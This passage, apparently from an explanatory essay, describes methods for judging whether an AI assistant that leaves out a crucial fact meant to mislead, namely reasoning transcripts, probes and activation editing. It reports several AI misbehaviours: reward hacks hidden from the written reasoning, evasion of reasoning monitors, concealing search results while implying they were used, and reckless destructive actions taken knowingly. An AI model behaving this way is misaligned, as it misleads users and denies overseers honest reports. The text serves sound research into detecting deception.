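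If the replies don't differ, the user's knowledge probably didn't influence them. That is evidence against a considerate or calculating model, but it doesn't distinguish an unaware model from an indifferent one. A second reason for the omission could also hide the influence of a prediction, as in the programmer's case.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a warning. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that 29.4% of replies to requests for reading combined objections with affirmation, and that a study with 300 people found such ambiguous objections may fail to correct a false belief. An assistant that writes "coverage can vary by file type" has mentioned the problem, but a hurried user could still delete the photos. Human readers should therefore judge whether each reply would lead them to think the photos are safe.

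### Reading the original reasoning

Many models reason in writing before they reply. If that reasoning includes "the user will assume this includes photos," the investigator has a prediction made before the answer. The text that follows can also show how the assistant treated the prediction. It might continue "but they only asked how often it runs," which would suggest indifference, or "so they won't look for another app," which would suggest that the assistant used the prediction to choose its answer.

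Written reasons aren't always the real ones, so either continuation is only evidence, not proof, of why the assistant left out the exclusion. The prediction is harder to dismiss because the assistant wrote it down, though it may not have affected the reply.

A model's failure to mention what the user will think in its written reasoning doesn't prove that it never considered this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes evidence for this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The share of "reward hacks" (shortcuts that exploit the grading) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

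Over the same run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably taught the model to mention shortcuts less often, but not to take fewer of them.

These rates can illustrate how much an investigator should conclude from silence. Assume that a model with foresight leaves its prediction out of its reasoning as often as Google's model left out its shortcuts, and that a model without foresight never writes one. Starting from 50%, silence lowers the estimate to

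0.112 / (0.112 + 1) = 10.1%

at the rate from the start of training, but only to

0.364 / (0.364 + 1) = 26.7%

at the rate from the end. The actual rates for predictions about users could be quite different, and nobody has measured them in a case like this one.

They may well be higher, because a model doesn't need several written steps to predict that someone will take "files" to include photos. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarizes Google's finding that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but then does worse on hard tasks. Leaving a simple prediction about a user unwritten is unlikely to hurt performance in this way. An indifferent model has even less reason to write the prediction down, since it doesn't use the prediction to choose its reply.

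How a developer trained the model therefore affects what we can infer when its reasoning doesn't mention misleading anyone. Mowshowitz also quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic states that reinforcement learning neither rewarded nor penalized the content of the model's reasoning. But earlier training included examples of previous models' reasoning.

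Anthropic also checked whether the reasoning contained hidden information, such as a code in its punctuation. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning for 11,000 math problems and another on a paraphrase that would have destroyed most such codes. The two copies did about equally well, so any hidden code contributed little to the model's performance in math. The test doesn't rule out thoughts that the model never writes down in any form.

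### Probing and editing activations

Reading activations has an advantage over asking the model a question later, because researchers can recover the activations from the original conversation. If they run the same text through the same model, they get practically the same activations as when the assistant replied. They need the exact version of the model and everything in its context, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. They should also read the activations before the end of the reply, since the finished sentence may reveal the misunderstanding.

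A probe for this case could be trained on pairs of conversations like those in the previous test, in which the user has read about either timing or coverage. It would have to work on apps and omissions that weren't in its training data, such as a travel policy that excludes skiing. If it detects in the backup conversation that the user will misunderstand, the necessary information was available while the assistant wrote. If it detects nothing, the assistant may have lacked the information or represented it in a form the probe can't read.

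Researchers can then edit the activations so that the model treats the user as someone who knows about the exclusion. As in the earlier editing experiments, a changed reply is informative only if random edits don't produce it, and an unchanged reply may mean that the edit failed. Researchers can check for this by applying the same edit again and asking the model whether the user knows that the app excludes photos. If the edit changes this answer but not the reply, it reached information that the model can report but apparently didn't use in the reply.

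In an indifferent model, the probe would detect the coming misunderstanding, and the edit would change what the model says about the user but not its reply. An unaware model could give similar results if it had the information but never combined it into a prediction. In a calculating model, the edit should make the assistant more likely to mention the exclusion.

When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.5's internal representations of being tested, the model's misbehavior increased modestly in automated tests. Suppressing randomly chosen features as a control had a similar but weaker effect. Without this control, Anthropic could have attributed the whole increase to the model no longer recognizing a test.

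### An omission by Claude Opus 4.5

The same system card describes a real omission that Anthropic examined in this way. In an automated test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model what it would most like to look up. The model searched for news about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The testing program returned fake reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team during a scandal. The model's instructions said that the user wouldn't see the search results. The model ignored the reports and described recent progress in the field from prior knowledge, as if it had found this in its search.

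Anthropic examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into millions of features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature for prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model, was active on the fake reports. Features labeled "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were active before the reply, and a feature for fake explanations became active as the reply continued.

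Anthropic concluded that the model had recognized the reports as planted and had internally treated its silence as concealment. Anthropic traced the behavior to training that taught the model to ignore suspicious search results. The model may therefore have been trying to resist manipulation, without aiming to give the user a false belief.

This is much better evidence than a later confession, because the features were active while the model was writing. But the features relate to concealment in general, and Anthropic reports no feature for what the user would believe. It also doesn't report that editing these features changed the reply, so they may not have caused the omission. Feature labels can also be too broad, since another feature, labeled as fraud and deception, was active when the model played a human character in a harmless role-play.

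Anthropic also had the model continue the conversation by writing the user's next message. In the published example, the user asks whether the search returned anything "surprising or concerning", then reveals that they are a researcher who planted the results. This fails to predict what a misled user would write, in the same way as the simulated English learners, because a real user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Still, the message shows that the model could recognize the omission as a problem. Anthropic also had it write 30 analyses of the exchange, and 12 mentioned that the reply could seem uncooperative or deceptive.

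A second case in the system card shows how strongly a cue can affect such results. Because of a formatting error in the test, the model saw two versions of a file, one with harmless advice and the other with instructions for escaping the model's restrictions. The model told the user only about the harmless version. When it then wrote the user's next message, the user was noticeably concerned in 5 out of 10 attempts. When Anthropic supplied the opening words "Why are you", the user was concerned in all 10.

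In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports a finding closer to indifference. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive. If so, the model recognizes a problem and continues anyway. But recognizing that an action crosses a line is different from predicting what someone will believe. To show foresight in the backup case, researchers would have to find that the model predicted the user would think the photos were safe.
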